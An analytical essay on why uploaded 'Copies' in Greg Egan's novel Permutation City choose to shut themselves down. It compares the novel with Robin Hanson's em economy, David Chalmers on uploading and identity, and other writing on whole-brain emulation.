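# Copies bailing out in Greg Egan's Permutation City and the psychology of uploaded people

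## Paul Durham's fifth Copy and the blocked exit

In *Permutation City* (1994), a science-fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan, clinics can scan a person's brain and body and run the scan as software. Egan calls such a program a Copy. Outside the novel, it is usually called an upload or emulation. A Copy has the memories and character of the person who was scanned, known as the original, and it lives in a simulated world. It can also use a command to stop running, which Egan's characters call "baling out" (more commonly spelled "bailing out"). Many Copies do this within hours of waking. Their reasons bear on whether a person who woke up as software would want to go on, a question that writers on mind uploading also ask.

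In the acknowledgments of *Permutation City* (1994), Egan credits parts of the book to the story "Dust", which *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* printed in July 1992. In the novel, Copies grow out of the computer models of patients that surgeons and drug researchers use. By 2020 scanners can measure single synapses without surgery. In 2024 a Boston neurosurgeon, John Vines, runs the first conscious Copy, of himself, in a crude virtual reality, and the headlines are all about immortality. The Copy takes almost three hours of outside time to say his first words. He says that it is like being buried alive, that he has changed his mind, and that he wants to be let out. Vines shuts him down, then reruns the identical simulation several times, reasoning that an exact repetition cannot cause any additional distress.

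By 2045 the technology is better, but a Copy still runs at best seventeen times slower than a living brain. Spreading a Copy over more computers does not help, because communication between them takes more time than the extra power saves. In a later chapter, a detective explains to a witness that Copies are legally software, not people, and that nothing a Copy says will stand up in court.

### The lever

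Paul Durham lives in Sydney and is about to turn forty-five. He inherited a retail business young, had no interest in running it, and was drifting when the news of Vines's Copy gave him a purpose. He came to think that only a Copy could answer some questions about consciousness and identity, and he has spent ten years trying to make a Copy of himself who will stay and help answer them. Four have refused, and in Egan's synopsis of *Permutation City* (2007) they "keep changing their mind". The prologue, set in June 2045, follows the fifth. Egan mostly calls this Copy Paul and the original Durham.

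Paul wakes rested in what looks like his own sunlit bedroom, with a nagging sense of having done something foolish, and then remembers what it was. When the panic subsides, his one coherent thought is "I don't want to be here." He also remembers that before the scan he predicted his reactions would come in four stages: panic, regret, analysis, acceptance. He has got through two of them and tells himself that this is good progress. He had assumed that analysis would lead to acceptance, but it leads him to try to bail out.

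The Copy briefly hopes that he is still flesh and blood, since his last clear memory is of lying on a trolley at the clinic. He speaks a password and a control window appears in midair, confirming that he is a Copy. He stays naked and does not open the bedroom door, because one or two ordinary actions might start him thinking of himself as real and make it harder to leave. He also hurries, because the earlier Copies seemed to find the decision more traumatic the longer they waited.

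The bail-out command is several menus down, under utilities and then emergencies, behind a cheerful icon of a cartoon figure hanging from a parachute. Paul touches it, lets a warning play, and confirms that he wants to shut down this Copy of Paul Durham. A red metal box appears at his feet with a parachute inside. He straps it on, closes his eyes and makes a speech to Durham, telling him to stop wasting his life on something he isn't strong enough to carry through. He has little hope of persuading him, because he remembers being Durham and shrugging off the same speech from earlier Copies. When he pulls the release lever, it comes off in his hand.

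The parachute pack contains only a note from Durham. He writes that on the night after the scan, he looked back over his preparations and concluded that ambivalence had poisoned his attitude right up to the last moment. He had realized this too late for this Copy, and he could not afford to throw the scan away and pay for another. So he delayed waking the Copy and found someone to alter the virtual environment's software. He admits that this was not strictly legal, and trusts that the Copy will accept the situation with "dignity and equanimity".

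Paul first thinks he cannot have blocked the exit, because he would never have agreed to the scan without it as a last resort. But he can also see how he came to do it. Once the scan was over, the Copy's future was no longer Durham's own, so Durham had nothing to fear from it and could pass off removing the exit as an excess of self-control. Paul recognises himself in this and is ashamed.

Technical international software standards make the exit compulsory, and Egan is explicit that the rights of Copies had nothing to do with it. Paul does not think the word suicide applies to someone who is not legally human. The publisher's blurb for the October 1995 US paperback, quoted on FictionDB's *Permutation City* page, wrongly describes a Copy who bails out as waking up to "normal flesh-and-blood life again". In the prologue, nothing passes back to the original. The program stops, and Durham, who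 has been awake all along, knows only what he saw from outside. Paul does talk to himself about waking and reclaiming his body, but Egan puts "reclaim" in quotation marks, and the waking Paul has in mind includes forgetting. If the exit did return people to their bodies, the number who take it would need no explanation.

### How many leave

Paul knows the statistics. Ninety-eight per cent of Copies are of people who were very old or terminally ill, most of whom had already spent millions on conventional medicine. Fifteen per cent of these Copies decide, usually within hours of waking, that they cannot face living this way. Copies of the young and healthy, who were merely curious and know that they have a sound body outside, have so far bailed out at a rate of one hundred per cent.

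Egan does not say how many people are in that last group. It includes Durham's own Copies, and if it includes only a handful of others, the round figure means much less than it seems to. The group is also a small share of all Copies. Out of a thousand, about 980 are Copies of old or dying people, and about 147 of those leave. Even if the other twenty are all Copies of young, healthy people and all leave, the total is 167, or one in six, so most Copies in the novel stay.

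Durham's first four Copies each lasted less than fifteen subjective minutes, or up to about four and a quarter hours in the outside world. They abused him, complained of their plight and shut themselves down, and he learned almost nothing from them. He then reran them hundreds of times with changes to their surroundings, hoping to find some trick or distraction that would keep them from wanting to leave, but nothing worked. That is fair evidence that their surroundings were not the problem. But every run started from one of four scans of the same man, so we can learn a good deal about Durham from them and very little about anyone else.

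### Why Paul wants to go

Paul's surroundings are part of the problem. His apartment and the view from its window are convincing, but he has almost nowhere to go. The other doors in the building are sealed, with nothing behind them, and the people in the street are recordings that he can neither stop nor talk to. At the corner of the block, the pavement slides backwards under his feet like a treadmill. Visitors from outside would have to slow down their minds by a factor of seventeen, so that an afternoon with a Copy takes half a week, and most relatives prefer to send video. A telepresence robot would let Paul into the real world, but everything there would move too fast for him to do more than watch in a daze. He knows that computers will get faster, but he does not see how he can stand living this way until then.

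Paul, the Copy, resents the continued existence of Durham, his original, more. While Paul does what the research demands, Durham has the apartment and the money, and sleeps with Elizabeth, his partner. A Copy whose original has died has no such rival, which may well be why Copies of healthy people bail out so much more often than Copies of the dying. Paul's own wording suggests this too, because he singles out the fact that the healthy still have a living body outside. But the figures alone can't confirm this explanation, since the dying are also older and had run out of other things to try.

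Paul wonders how he could have agreed to this for the fifth time, when nobody had deceived him and he knew every drawback. His answer is that he had never imagined being the one inside. While preparing for the scan he told himself that he was rehearsing "making do with vicarious freedom", and he partly was, but he was also taking comfort from the man who would get up off the trolley and go home. Durham drew his courage from that future, which held nothing to fear, but the Copy wakes up inside. If this is right, Durham's usual remedy of strengthening his resolve and trying again could not work, because the resolve itself came from expecting to be outside. It would also explain why he dismissed the warnings of four earlier Copies as the talk of men who had lost their nerve.

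Paul also seems to lose little by leaving. With his hand on the lever, he tells himself that he is nothing, "a soon-to-be-forgotten dream". He rarely remembers his dreams and sees no tragedy in that. Everything he was up to the scan survives in Durham, so only a few minutes will be lost. A Copy whose original is dead could not take this comfort. Paul himself is not sure of it. It occurs to him that a dream is not a life, and he pulls the lever before finishing the thought. The comfort also weakens by the hour, because the longer he runs, the more there is that Durham does not share, so he has reason to hurry.

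### Staying

With the exit blocked, the Copy does the ordinary things he had been avoiding. He takes a twenty-minute shower, partly to run up Durham's computing bill, then dresses and eats breakfast. He makes a shallow cut in his arm with a kitchen knife and considers cutting his wrists, but supposes that Durham would let him die and restart the model without the knife.

Later, out on the recorded street, he turns his face to the sun and stretches. "Existence was beginning to seduce him", Egan writes. He feels a bodily desire to stay whole and to last, even though a more real version of his body exists elsewhere. Paul begins to think of improvements: he might talk Durham into restoring his communications, or have himself suspended until the computers catch up with real time. He no longer knows whether he wants the exit or the chance of virtual immortality. He does see one way to make the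 choice his own, so he announces aloud that he will not be a guinea pig and will cooperate only as an equal partner.

Durham, who has been listening, opens a window and agrees at once, in a squeak that the software has to replay four octaves lower. He says they are equals and that he would not have it any other way. But he does not offer to repair the exit, and when he restores Paul's communications, he allows only incoming data.

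*Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000), a study of the novel in *Science Fiction Studies*, describes Paul as the first Copy of a still-living person to survive, won over by digital existence once Durham has denied him the way out. This is a fair account of the prologue, but it leaves open whether Paul has discovered that he wants to live or is making the best of being trapped. On his first night he asks himself whether he still wants to wake from the dream, and reflects that the question is academic.

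The later 2045 chapters offer a partial answer. Durham runs Paul in coarser and coarser steps of time, then computes his moments out of order, and Paul notices nothing as he counts to ten. From this Paul arrives at what becomes the dust theory, that the universe is a cloud of random events with no inherent order, from which coherent patterns, including conscious observers, assemble themselves. Durham later concludes from it that a Copy's experience continues somewhere even after its program has stopped. Partway through the experiments, Paul asks himself again whether he wants to bail out. This time his answer is an emphatic no, because he is close to answering questions that Durham never dared to ask. He now has his own reason to stay, which he did not have on the street.

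Elizabeth has told Durham that she thinks the whole project is disturbed, and Durham proposes to pause Paul while he thinks it over. Paul, who could not get himself switched off in the prologue, now cannot prevent it. He is sure that he would never be restarted, and that Durham would go back to the scan, begin again with a more manageable subject, and perhaps skip the experiments that had made Paul who he was. He protests that Durham has no right, and the chapter ends with Durham reaching for something offscreen.

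According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, a later chapter reveals that the Paul of these scenes was the flesh-and-blood Durham, inside the virtual environment without his memories of anything after the scan. Elizabeth had arranged the deception so that he would go through what his Copies had endured. If so, the lever could not have worked, because there was no program to stop, and believing he was a Copy was enough to cause his despair in the prologue. It also means that Farnell's survivor was not a Copy, so the bail-out rate among the healthy is still one hundred per cent.

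The chapters set in 2050 cast doubt on even this much. Thomas Riemann, a rich Copy to whom Durham is trying to sell something, has an assistant look into Durham's past. According to the file, Durham entered the psychiatric ward of Blacktown Hospital in September 2035 and had corrective brain surgery in November 2045, a period that covers the whole decade of the experiments. His father ran a delicatessen until 2032, although in the 2045 chapters he dies in 2023 and leaves Durham a chain of shops. Durham admits to Riemann that he suffered from elaborate delusions and says he still finds the memories convincing. If so, the four Copies and their reruns may have existed only in his head, and the statistics, which the reader learns as something Paul knows, are no more reliable than he is. Durham's account is not the only evidence of bailing out, however. Peer, a Copy who has never met him, once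 came close to doing it for reasons that had more to do with money.

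## Riemann, Peer and Maria, Copies who go on living

Peer used to be David Hawthorne, a healthy marketing executive who fell sixty metres to his death while rock-climbing. His last scan was four years old, so the Copy who woke from it could not remember the fall and never found out whether it was an accident. Insurers refused full life cover to anyone with a scan on file, and the coroner's open verdict ruled out a payment from the one substitute policy Hawthorne had bought. So within a few subjective hours, the Copy could no longer afford his virtual apartment, or even a body. He became a mind watching a set of screens, running at least thirty times slower than real time, which was too slow for any employer.

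As a living man, Hawthorne had liked to go camping and remind himself that money was a convenient fiction, since he could in principle live in the woods without it. His Copy had lost that comfort, because somebody had to pay for every thought he had. His friends had sent recorded goodbyes. He was getting ready to bail out when Kate, another Copy, called to welcome him on behalf of a committee of poor Copies. She told him that thousands of them lived at slowdowns of thirty, sixty or worse, and that if he couldn't bear it he could suspend himself and hope for cheaper computers. Egan writes that she hardly had to argue, because her presence alone had improved his outlook.

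Durham tried hundreds of changes of scene on his Copies and none of them chose to stay, whereas a single conversation persuaded Hawthorne to go on living. But the cases also differ in that Hawthorne had no living original to resent. He lacked money and company, and Kate could offer him company and show him how people managed without money.

### The Solipsist Nation

Three subjective weeks later, when almost four years had passed in the outside world, Hawthorne caught up with the news and began to cry. He told Kate that the world outside was still the only one that mattered to him, and that everything in his new life was "beautiful, inconsequential fiction". She offered him a program that would find and remove his misgivings about abandoning the world. It adjusts the strengths of the connections in his model brain by trial and error, running and discarding a few billion stripped-down versions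 of him, until it finds the smallest change that removes the misgivings. Hawthorne called it a do-it-yourself lobotomy. They argued for hours over whether accepting his situation naturally differed from imposing acceptance on himself, and then he ran it. By that time the decision seemed to him like more fiction. He felt he had to mark the change with a new name, and chose Peer.

Peer and Kate call themselves Solipsist Nation, after an interactive play by the philosopher and playwright Daniel Lebesgue. His stated aim was to take whatever people revere as essentially human and grind it into dust. His followers write manifestos and plans for virtual utopias, but in everyday speech the phrase means a Copy who has stopped deferring to the outside world. Such Copies redesign their surroundings, bodies and characters to suit themselves, and they hardly mind a slowdown that cuts them off from the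 living. Peer says that one computation a year would be enough for him. Lebesgue disappeared in 2036, and nobody knows whether he became a recluse, suspended himself or bailed out.

After the first edit, Peer makes many more. He removes petty jealousies and a tendency toward depression and guilt, and he adds and drops talents and cravings as he likes. A core of values survives, including the will to go on living. He has asked himself whether Hawthorne achieved the immortality he paid for or died along the way. He finds no answer, so he decides to be satisfied with the existence of someone who believes he was once Hawthorne.

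### Riemann in Frankfurt

Thomas Riemann, the rich Copy to whom Durham tries to sell immortality, has none of Peer's money troubles, because a foundation he set up before his death owns the computers he runs on. He died an old man, has been a Copy for almost four subjective months, and is still working out how much of his old life to imitate. His office window shows the view north across the river in Frankfurt, which he considers as honest as any alternative. An elevator takes him from the office to his house, sixteen stories "above" it, although the views from the two places contradict this. He won't ride a simulated train through a simulated crowd, because he hopes one day to ride a real one in a robot body and doesn't want years of perfect imitation to spoil it.

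Riemann almost always agrees to see visitors from outside. He is flattered that they slow their brains down to talk to him, but he also values the discomfort. A visitor can drink coffee and shake his hand while lying motionless on a couch in another world, which reminds Riemann that he is a Copy. He thinks a Copy can go mad either by brooding on the machinery behind every surface or by slipping into a fantasy in which nothing has changed. He mixes himself a drink of Confidence and Optimism from two decanters, and it acts directly on his model brain. After Durham's visit he starts on a glass of it, stops before it can settle his mind for him, and finally pours the rest on the carpet, whereas Peer would probably have finished it.

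Riemann also expects to become a citizen. His foundation lobbies for changes in the law, and he has a report predicting full human rights for Copies, in Europe at least, by the early 2060s. Durham describes the publicity campaign with some admiration. Every year the campaigners choose a few terminally ill children for scanning and resurrection, and they discreetly sponsor a sitcom about working-class Copies. The campaign presents Copies as disabled people, "a kind of radical amputee", and its supporters shout down anyone who complains about rich immortals as a neo-Nazi.

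The comparison suits Riemann, who misses trains and streets and wants them back, much better than it suits Peer, who says human rights are for people who want to play at being human. To make the point, Peer pulls out his own heart, which goes on beating in his hand. The campaign would also affect how people thought of bailing out, because a Copy with full human rights could not dismiss the word "suicide" on the grounds that he was not legally a person, as Paul could in the prologue.

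Riemann had the damage of his last surgery edited out of his scan, but he deliberately kept a scar on his right forearm from his old life. It dates from the death of a woman called Anna, sixty-five years earlier. He was responsible for her death, and nobody has ever connected him with it. He has an excuse ready, since the man who committed the crime is dead and Riemann watched the cremation. But he strokes the scar while Durham talks, and later wonders whether the offer of sanctuary is a form of blackmail.

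### Dust

Durham's offer depends on the dust theory, which began with Paul's scrambled count to ten. If the order of a Copy's moments makes no difference to his experience, Durham reasons, perhaps only the pattern matters, and it need not come from a computer. Among all the events scattered across space and time, some will happen to make up the Copy's next moment, and others the one after that. So when the program stops, the Copy carries on in whatever events fit, together with some history that explains how he got there. Durham believes that this has happened to him many times, and that after each shutdown he woke to a different explanation of his past. On this theory bailing out is no escape, because every Copy who has done it goes on living somewhere.

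In *The Dust Theory* (2007), a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan says he does not take the theory very seriously, although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers object that a string of states can be conscious only if each state causes the next. Egan answers that, according to the theory, causation is only correlation between states, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. He also concedes that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's final state was bound to be the same however the computer reached it.

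Egan's own objection is that the world is too orderly. If every arrangement of the dust that contained observers were real, arrangements with chaotic events would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one. We would then expect to see chaos, and we don't. This seems a good reason to doubt the theory. It also makes Durham's version of survival less inviting, because a Copy who did continue in the dust would very probably arrive somewhere chaotic.

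In the novel, however, Durham's plan works. He takes money from rich clients and designs a universe that keeps building more computers for itself. He runs the first minute or two, switches it off and leaves the rest to the dust. Second versions of the clients go on living inside, as do a Copy of Durham and one of Maria Deluca, the programmer he hired. Peer and Kate also have clones there, which the city's architect hid in its code for a fee. The inhabitants, called Elysians, have no reason to fear running out of time or computing power.

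### Table legs

The Elysian Riemann punishes himself by reliving the crime over and over, as Farnell recounts, and carving a mark into his body for each repetition, but the body always heals. For Farnell, this proves that a Copy can suffer, although the pain comes from guilt and the cuts achieve nothing. Peer removed his tendency to guilt years before, with software that anyone could use, so Riemann's suffering lasts partly because he will not edit out his guilt. He cannot see himself as the innocent successor of a dead man. In statistics like the ones Paul remembers in the prologue, Riemann would count as a Copy who chose to stay.

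By then Peer has made 162,329 table legs on a lathe, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. His exoself, the software that supervises his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals. Before woodwork he contributed several new results to group theory, and before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets. He also spent sixty-seven years studying the brain, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction. He has lost interest in the other Elysians.

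Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complex Novelty* (2008), quotes this passage and calls it "utterly horrifying". Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, was working on what he called fun theory, an attempt to say what would make life worth living for people who could change anything about themselves. If Peer's workshop were all the future had to offer, he writes, "I don't know if I could bring myself to try." He objects that once Peer has altered himself to enjoy table legs, he might as well have chosen tic-tac-toe, or lain on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms, and that none of these is a worthy use of a human mind. The last table leg also taught Peer nothing new, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

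Yudkowsky goes on to argue that nobody needs to end up like Peer. Learning does use up fun, because you can't have the same insight twice. A second Rubik's Cube, for example, is never as surprising as the first. But each insight also brings harder problems within reach, and a more intelligent mind can enjoy problems that a simpler one can't understand, as people enjoy puzzles that are beyond a chimpanzee. So Peer should have made himself more intelligent as he went along. Yudkowsky thinks there is enough reason to hope that the supply of deep insights is endless, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

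Some of Yudkowsky's readers defended Peer in the comments. One pointed out that Peer took up woodwork because the exoself chose it at random, not because he had run out of better things to do, and that something harder might well come next. The passage supports this, which weakens the charge that Egan thought group theory and opera exhausted the possibilities. But it doesn't make Peer's time at the lathe much better. Another reader argued that nothing is wrong if Peer has wired himself to find complete satisfaction in carving, because he is then completely satisfied. On this view, Yudkowsky is judging Peer by tastes that Peer no longer has, and Yudkowsky didn't choose his own love of insight either.

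Peer could add that he agreed to all this. Hawthorne knew what the first edit would do, argued about it for hours, and could have bailed out or suspended himself instead. His consent is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Peer is a victim, but it is less useful as evidence that his life is good, because he would report the same satisfaction whatever the exoself had selected for him. When he was deciding whether to join Kate in Durham's city, he refused to edit away his doubts and told her that "Equanimity is death," so he might have had some sympathy with Yudkowsky at that point.

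### Maria wakes

Maria is in her early thirties and healthy when Durham hires her, and unlike Riemann and Hawthorne, she leaves a living original behind. She has no objection to Copies in principle, and tells her boyfriend that when the time comes she would rather be a "software mongrel" than dead. When her mother, Francesca, is dying of cancer, Maria begs her to have a scan. She promises not to run it until Francesca would want to wake, whether that means waiting for the end of slowdown or for an organic body. Francesca refuses. She accepts that Copies are intelligent, but she would not regard one as herself, and having a scan would not make her feel any better about dying.

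Maria reluctantly agrees to be scanned, and takes Durham's money because she hopes it will save her mother, Francesca. Farnell compares the deal to Faust's. Her Copy wakes in Elysium after seven thousand years and is furious with Durham for waking her. He has done so because intelligent life has evolved from the simulated bacteria she designed for him, and he wants her there when he makes contact with it. She has lost everyone she knew, and can never find out whether Francesca changed her mind about being scanned. She feels that she has been buried alive, which is also how the first Copy described the experience.

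Maria's anger doesn't prove that Durham broke a promise, since Paul was furious too and had agreed to almost everything that happened to him. But agreeing to a scan is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to wake up alone in another universe, and the promise she made to her mother suggests she knew the difference. The evolved creatures hadn't agreed to any of it. Egan now regrets this part of the book most, and says that anyone who bred intelligent life this way would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would have to suffer and die.

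According to the prologue's figures, every Copy of a young and healthy person has bailed out so far, so Maria should want to leave too, yet she goes on living. Her case fits the suggestion that such Copies leave because of the original outside, since in Elysium the other Maria is out of reach and has no life that this Maria could envy or go back to. However, this is only one case, and she may not have had the usual way to bail out. Farnell writes that immortality has made death impossible for Peer, Riemann and Durham. But he also writes that Peer finally gives up the idea of being a single person, and that Durham rewrites himself so thoroughly that it amounts to dying. If so, an Elysian who wanted to stop could at least do what Durham did, and presumably Maria could too.

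Farnell thinks the fates of these Copies appear to confirm that only a finite life is bearable, although he allows that the novel leaves the question open. This reading fits Durham best. It is a weaker explanation for Riemann, who brought his guilt with him, and for Maria, who is miserable as soon as she wakes. It cannot explain the Copies in the prologue, who bail out within hours, much too soon to have grown bored with living forever.

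At the end of the novel, Elysium is collapsing, and its people are starting another universe to escape into. Durham does not want to go because he has had enough after twenty-five lives, but Maria talks him into coming. He agrees, and rebuilds his mind so that he can face it. Afterwards she wonders whether he has given himself the strength to carry on, or has died without telling her.

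## Robin Hanson's willing uploads and the doubts about them

Nobody has yet woken a human upload, so we have nothing to check Egan's bail-out rates against. In 2016 the blog Slate Star Codex called the history of attempts to simulate a nematode worm, which has only a few neurons, "a litany of failures". Anyone who wants to know how uploads would feel has to reason from what living people are like. Robin Hanson, an American economist, has been doing this since 1994, and he expects most uploads to be glad to exist.

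### The contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that scientists learn to model small parts of the brain, such as single cells, before they can design a human-level intelligence from scratch. They could then move a whole brain onto a computer piece by piece, as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what it does. Hanson thinks some people would agree to this even if the scan destroyed their brains. Investors would pay for the scans because uploads could earn wages.

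Hanson doesn't expect every upload to be content. One with no connection to the world "would likely go crazy or attempt suicide", he writes, and so would most early models that got details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions. This is close to what Egan describes, though Hanson offers no evidence for it. He thinks even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might make life worth living, and would be enough for an upload to write novels or do mathematics. Paul has far better senses and still tries to leave, but he can see and touch only a flat and a recorded street, so he is cut off from the world in roughly the way Hanson warns about.

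Hanson then considers a contract lawyer who is already an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, even if the copy has to repay a loan for her own hardware. If a few lawyers reason like this, they will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any one of them will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers will be copies of that one woman.

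Over time this would change the upload population, because the people who multiply are those who will work for little and "who value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with extreme and pliable values. Hanson also foresees that somebody might try drugs or torture on an upload, restarting each time from the same saved state. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. Durham tried something milder when he reran his Copies hundreds of times. It failed, but he had only himself to work with, while an investor could scan other people.

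Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, works out this world in far more detail and calls its inhabitants ems, short for emulations. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, works perhaps twelve hours of its own day in a virtual office, and earns little more than the rent on its hardware. Most ems are temporary copies who exist only for one short task. Hanson nevertheless writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em". He also expects them to have a right to suicide, so they could usually exit, as Egan's Copies can.

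Hanson's 1994 essay does not cite Egan. It refers instead to Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991) for a fictional account of scanning. Hanson's summary of the chapter of *The Age of Em* that covers suicide does not mention Egan. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked where the thousandfold speed came from, since Egan used the same figure in his novels. The reply, apparently from Hanson, did not mention Egan. It explained that ems of that speed could fit a career into the time the economy takes to double and still talk across a city without noticeable delay.

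### Who is left to ask

Egan's figures show how selection can hide the Copies who refuse to go on. If the two per cent of Copies who are not old or dying are all young and healthy, 833 of every thousand stay. A survey of those 833 would include only Copies who had chosen to go on living. It would miss the sixth of the thousand who refused, including all the young and healthy, so nobody could tell from it that clinics had ever scanned such people.

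Copying would hide even more. Suppose only one person in a thousand wanted to live as an upload. If she doubled her numbers thirty times, there would be more than a billion of her, and a survey would again find unanimous approval. The approval would be sincere, but it would look the same whether one or 833 of the first thousand people had accepted, so we couldn't use it to predict how the next person to wake up would feel. Hanson and Egan could both be right, since Hanson is mainly describing a population after generations of copying and Egan's figures describe people on their first day.

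Hanson needs only one willing person who is good at a job. Nobody in Egan's healthy group stays, but even if one healthy person in ten were willing to, a random group of twenty would contain no willing people about one time in eight.

The Slate Star Codex reviewer of *The Age of Em* accepts that selection would work and is alarmed by it. Hanson's society could "ignore the moral horror of 99% of the population" by copying the one per cent who don't mind. The reviewer also describes a scheme in which an employer gives one em a holiday every day, makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, so it starts work in excellent spirits. If asked whether they were happy to be alive, the copies would probably say yes, but they would be thinking of a life that none of them will go back to.

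A blogger at Econlib (2016) worries that living people would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If no law or scruple stopped them, they could choose docile people and enslave the copies. Hanson had already argued in *The Age of Em* that slavery would be possible but would bring in little profit, because a paid em costs hardly more than its hardware. That may be a good reason not to own slaves, but employers would also like docile workers who draw a wage. If those workers seldom complained, that would be poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

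### A body to live in

The first uploads would wake before any of this selection had happened, and their surroundings could matter a great deal. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue that an upload would still need a body, either robotic or simulated, because much of the human brain deals with the senses and muscles and is too entangled with the parts that plan and judge to be cleanly separated from them. A poor connection to the body, especially one with a delay, would spoil the feeling of being present. If the body was primitive or hard to control, Linssen and Lemmens think that "a type of claustrophobia might ensue".

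They also give some reasons for optimism. People adapt quickly to new bodies, and someone steering a robot by remote control soon feels present where the robot is. If another person holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin reacts as if the operator were in danger.

The novel fits this account only in part. Paul's simulated body works well, and he wants to leave anyway. A robot body would probably make him claustrophobic, because he runs so slowly that everything around it would move too fast for him. Peer had no body when he was about to bail out, and Kate's company persuaded him to stay before he got one back. Egan may have been wrong about how much a missing body would trouble someone. If he was right, company could matter more in the first few hours than a body that works well.

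Linssen and Lemmens don't think uploading would cure the fear of death. Backups and spare hardware could make death very unlikely, but an upload would know that whoever controlled the computer could erase it. They quote Ernest Becker, author of *The Denial of Death*, who thought an accident would be ten times more absurd, and so more threatening, if it deprived someone of 900 years of life instead of 90. This fear would presumably make most uploads slower to bail out. But Linssen and Lemmens also remark, in parentheses, that without the possibility of ending, uploaded people "would be trapped". An upload might fear being shut down and still be worse off with no way to shut itself down, as Paul was when the lever came off in his hand.

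They also describe a virtual reality study whose participants believed that a university would store avatars of them for generations. When the researchers admitted that nobody was going to save the avatars, the participants became so angry that the researchers felt they had to abandon the study. People seem to care a good deal about leaving something of themselves behind, and this might well bring volunteers to a scanning clinic. But the participants expected to go home afterwards, as Durham did, and none of them had to think about waking up as the stored avatar.

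### BioDave and DigiDave

Paul resents Durham for going on with the life they both remember. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a similar pair in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He supposes that a scan leaves Dave's brain and body intact, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is at best a copy. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but most people would say that Dave's friends and possessions belong with BioDave.

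This leads to an argument that uploading is never survival. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see why destroying the original should turn him into Dave. A closest-continuer theory resists the argument by holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. A Copy would then be the same person as the original if the original is dead, but not if he is still alive. If so, Egan's Copies of healthy people have lost something that the Copies of the dead have kept, and their higher bail-out rate reflects more than envy. The theory's drawback, as Chalmers points out, is that whether you survive depends on what happens to somebody else's body.

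Chalmers thinks optimists would do better to reply that Dave splits and survives as both. On that view, Paul would have as good a claim as Durham to the flat and the money, and a reason to be angry about losing them. Chalmers admits that this reply raises uncomfortable questions about DigiDave's rights. He leans towards thinking that a person could survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, a closely related case, and 31 per cent thought that they would die. Real volunteers would probably disagree in similar ways, and those who woke up believing that they were mere duplicates might be readier to leave.

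Hanson's first ems would have no such rival, because he expects the first scans to destroy the brain. A new em would still remember being human a moment earlier, and Hanson says somebody would have to convince it that it was the emulation. He expects the first volunteers to be at the peak of their careers, so they would probably be healthy. The novel gives no bail-out rate for Copies who were healthy when scanned and have no living original. Hawthorne comes closest, since he was healthy at his last scan and dead by the time his Copy woke. His Copy nearly bailed out before deciding to stay.

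Once ems started copying themselves, a copy could again have a rival for its job or spouse, as the contract lawyer's copy would. But the lawyer has already lived as an upload, and if she thinks about it, she knows that she may wake up as the one without the job or the spouse. Durham had never been a Copy when he agreed to the scan, and he expected to go home afterwards. Her consent is better informed than his, so there is some reason to expect fewer refusals among copies of uploads than among the first people scanned.

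### The forgotten party

In Hanson's economy, most working copies have to accept that they will end within hours. He wrote in 1994 that many people would dislike this because they would see it as death. Others would think it hardly worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made. He expected evolution to favour the second group. The Slate Star Codex reviewer points out that people in that group needn't be right for the forecast to come true, because they will be the ones who volunteer.

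Paul has nearly the same thought when he calls himself a soon-to-be-forgotten dream, but he treats it as a reason to leave. This is a problem for Hanson, because an em who thinks little is lost by ending at five in the afternoon might think the same about ending at nine in the morning, before the work is done. Employers would need ems who don't much mind ending but still take some pleasure in the day. Hanson could reply that selection would favor such ems.

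One reader of Overcoming Bias thought the party comparison was a trick. Alcohol does not restore the brain to an earlier state. If a drug did, somebody who took it halfway through a sentence would finish the sentence a second time when it wore off. The reader argued that such a drug amounts to keeping a spare copy of the brain, so the comparison assumes the case it was supposed to make familiar. The newsletter Exolymph (2016) objected more bluntly to Hanson's remark that uploaded soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. It said that when such a soldier dies, "that is still a death", whatever happens to the backup.

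Even if that is right, ems might accept it. The same Overcoming Bias reader suggested that selection could produce ems who know they are dying and are willing to, like honeybees. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman describes pressures that would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. But in a 2008 post, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* summarises, he expects older emulations to resent being pushed out by improved ones and warns that they could be dangerous.

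Hal Finney, whom Hanson thanks for comments on the 1994 essay, thought that ending a copy could be both a death and a small loss. *Re: Platonic materialism* (Finney 1997), a message to the Extropians mailing list, responds to a remark about *Permutation City* from Anders Sandberg, who later wrote about the ethics of emulation. Finney imagines that he is an upload and makes a copy of himself. The copy sees a sign saying "you are the copy" and stops less than a second later. Finney says that the copy is going to die and that setting this up would take some courage, but that "not much is lost" because the copy will have had only a fraction of a second of experience that the other Finney lacks.

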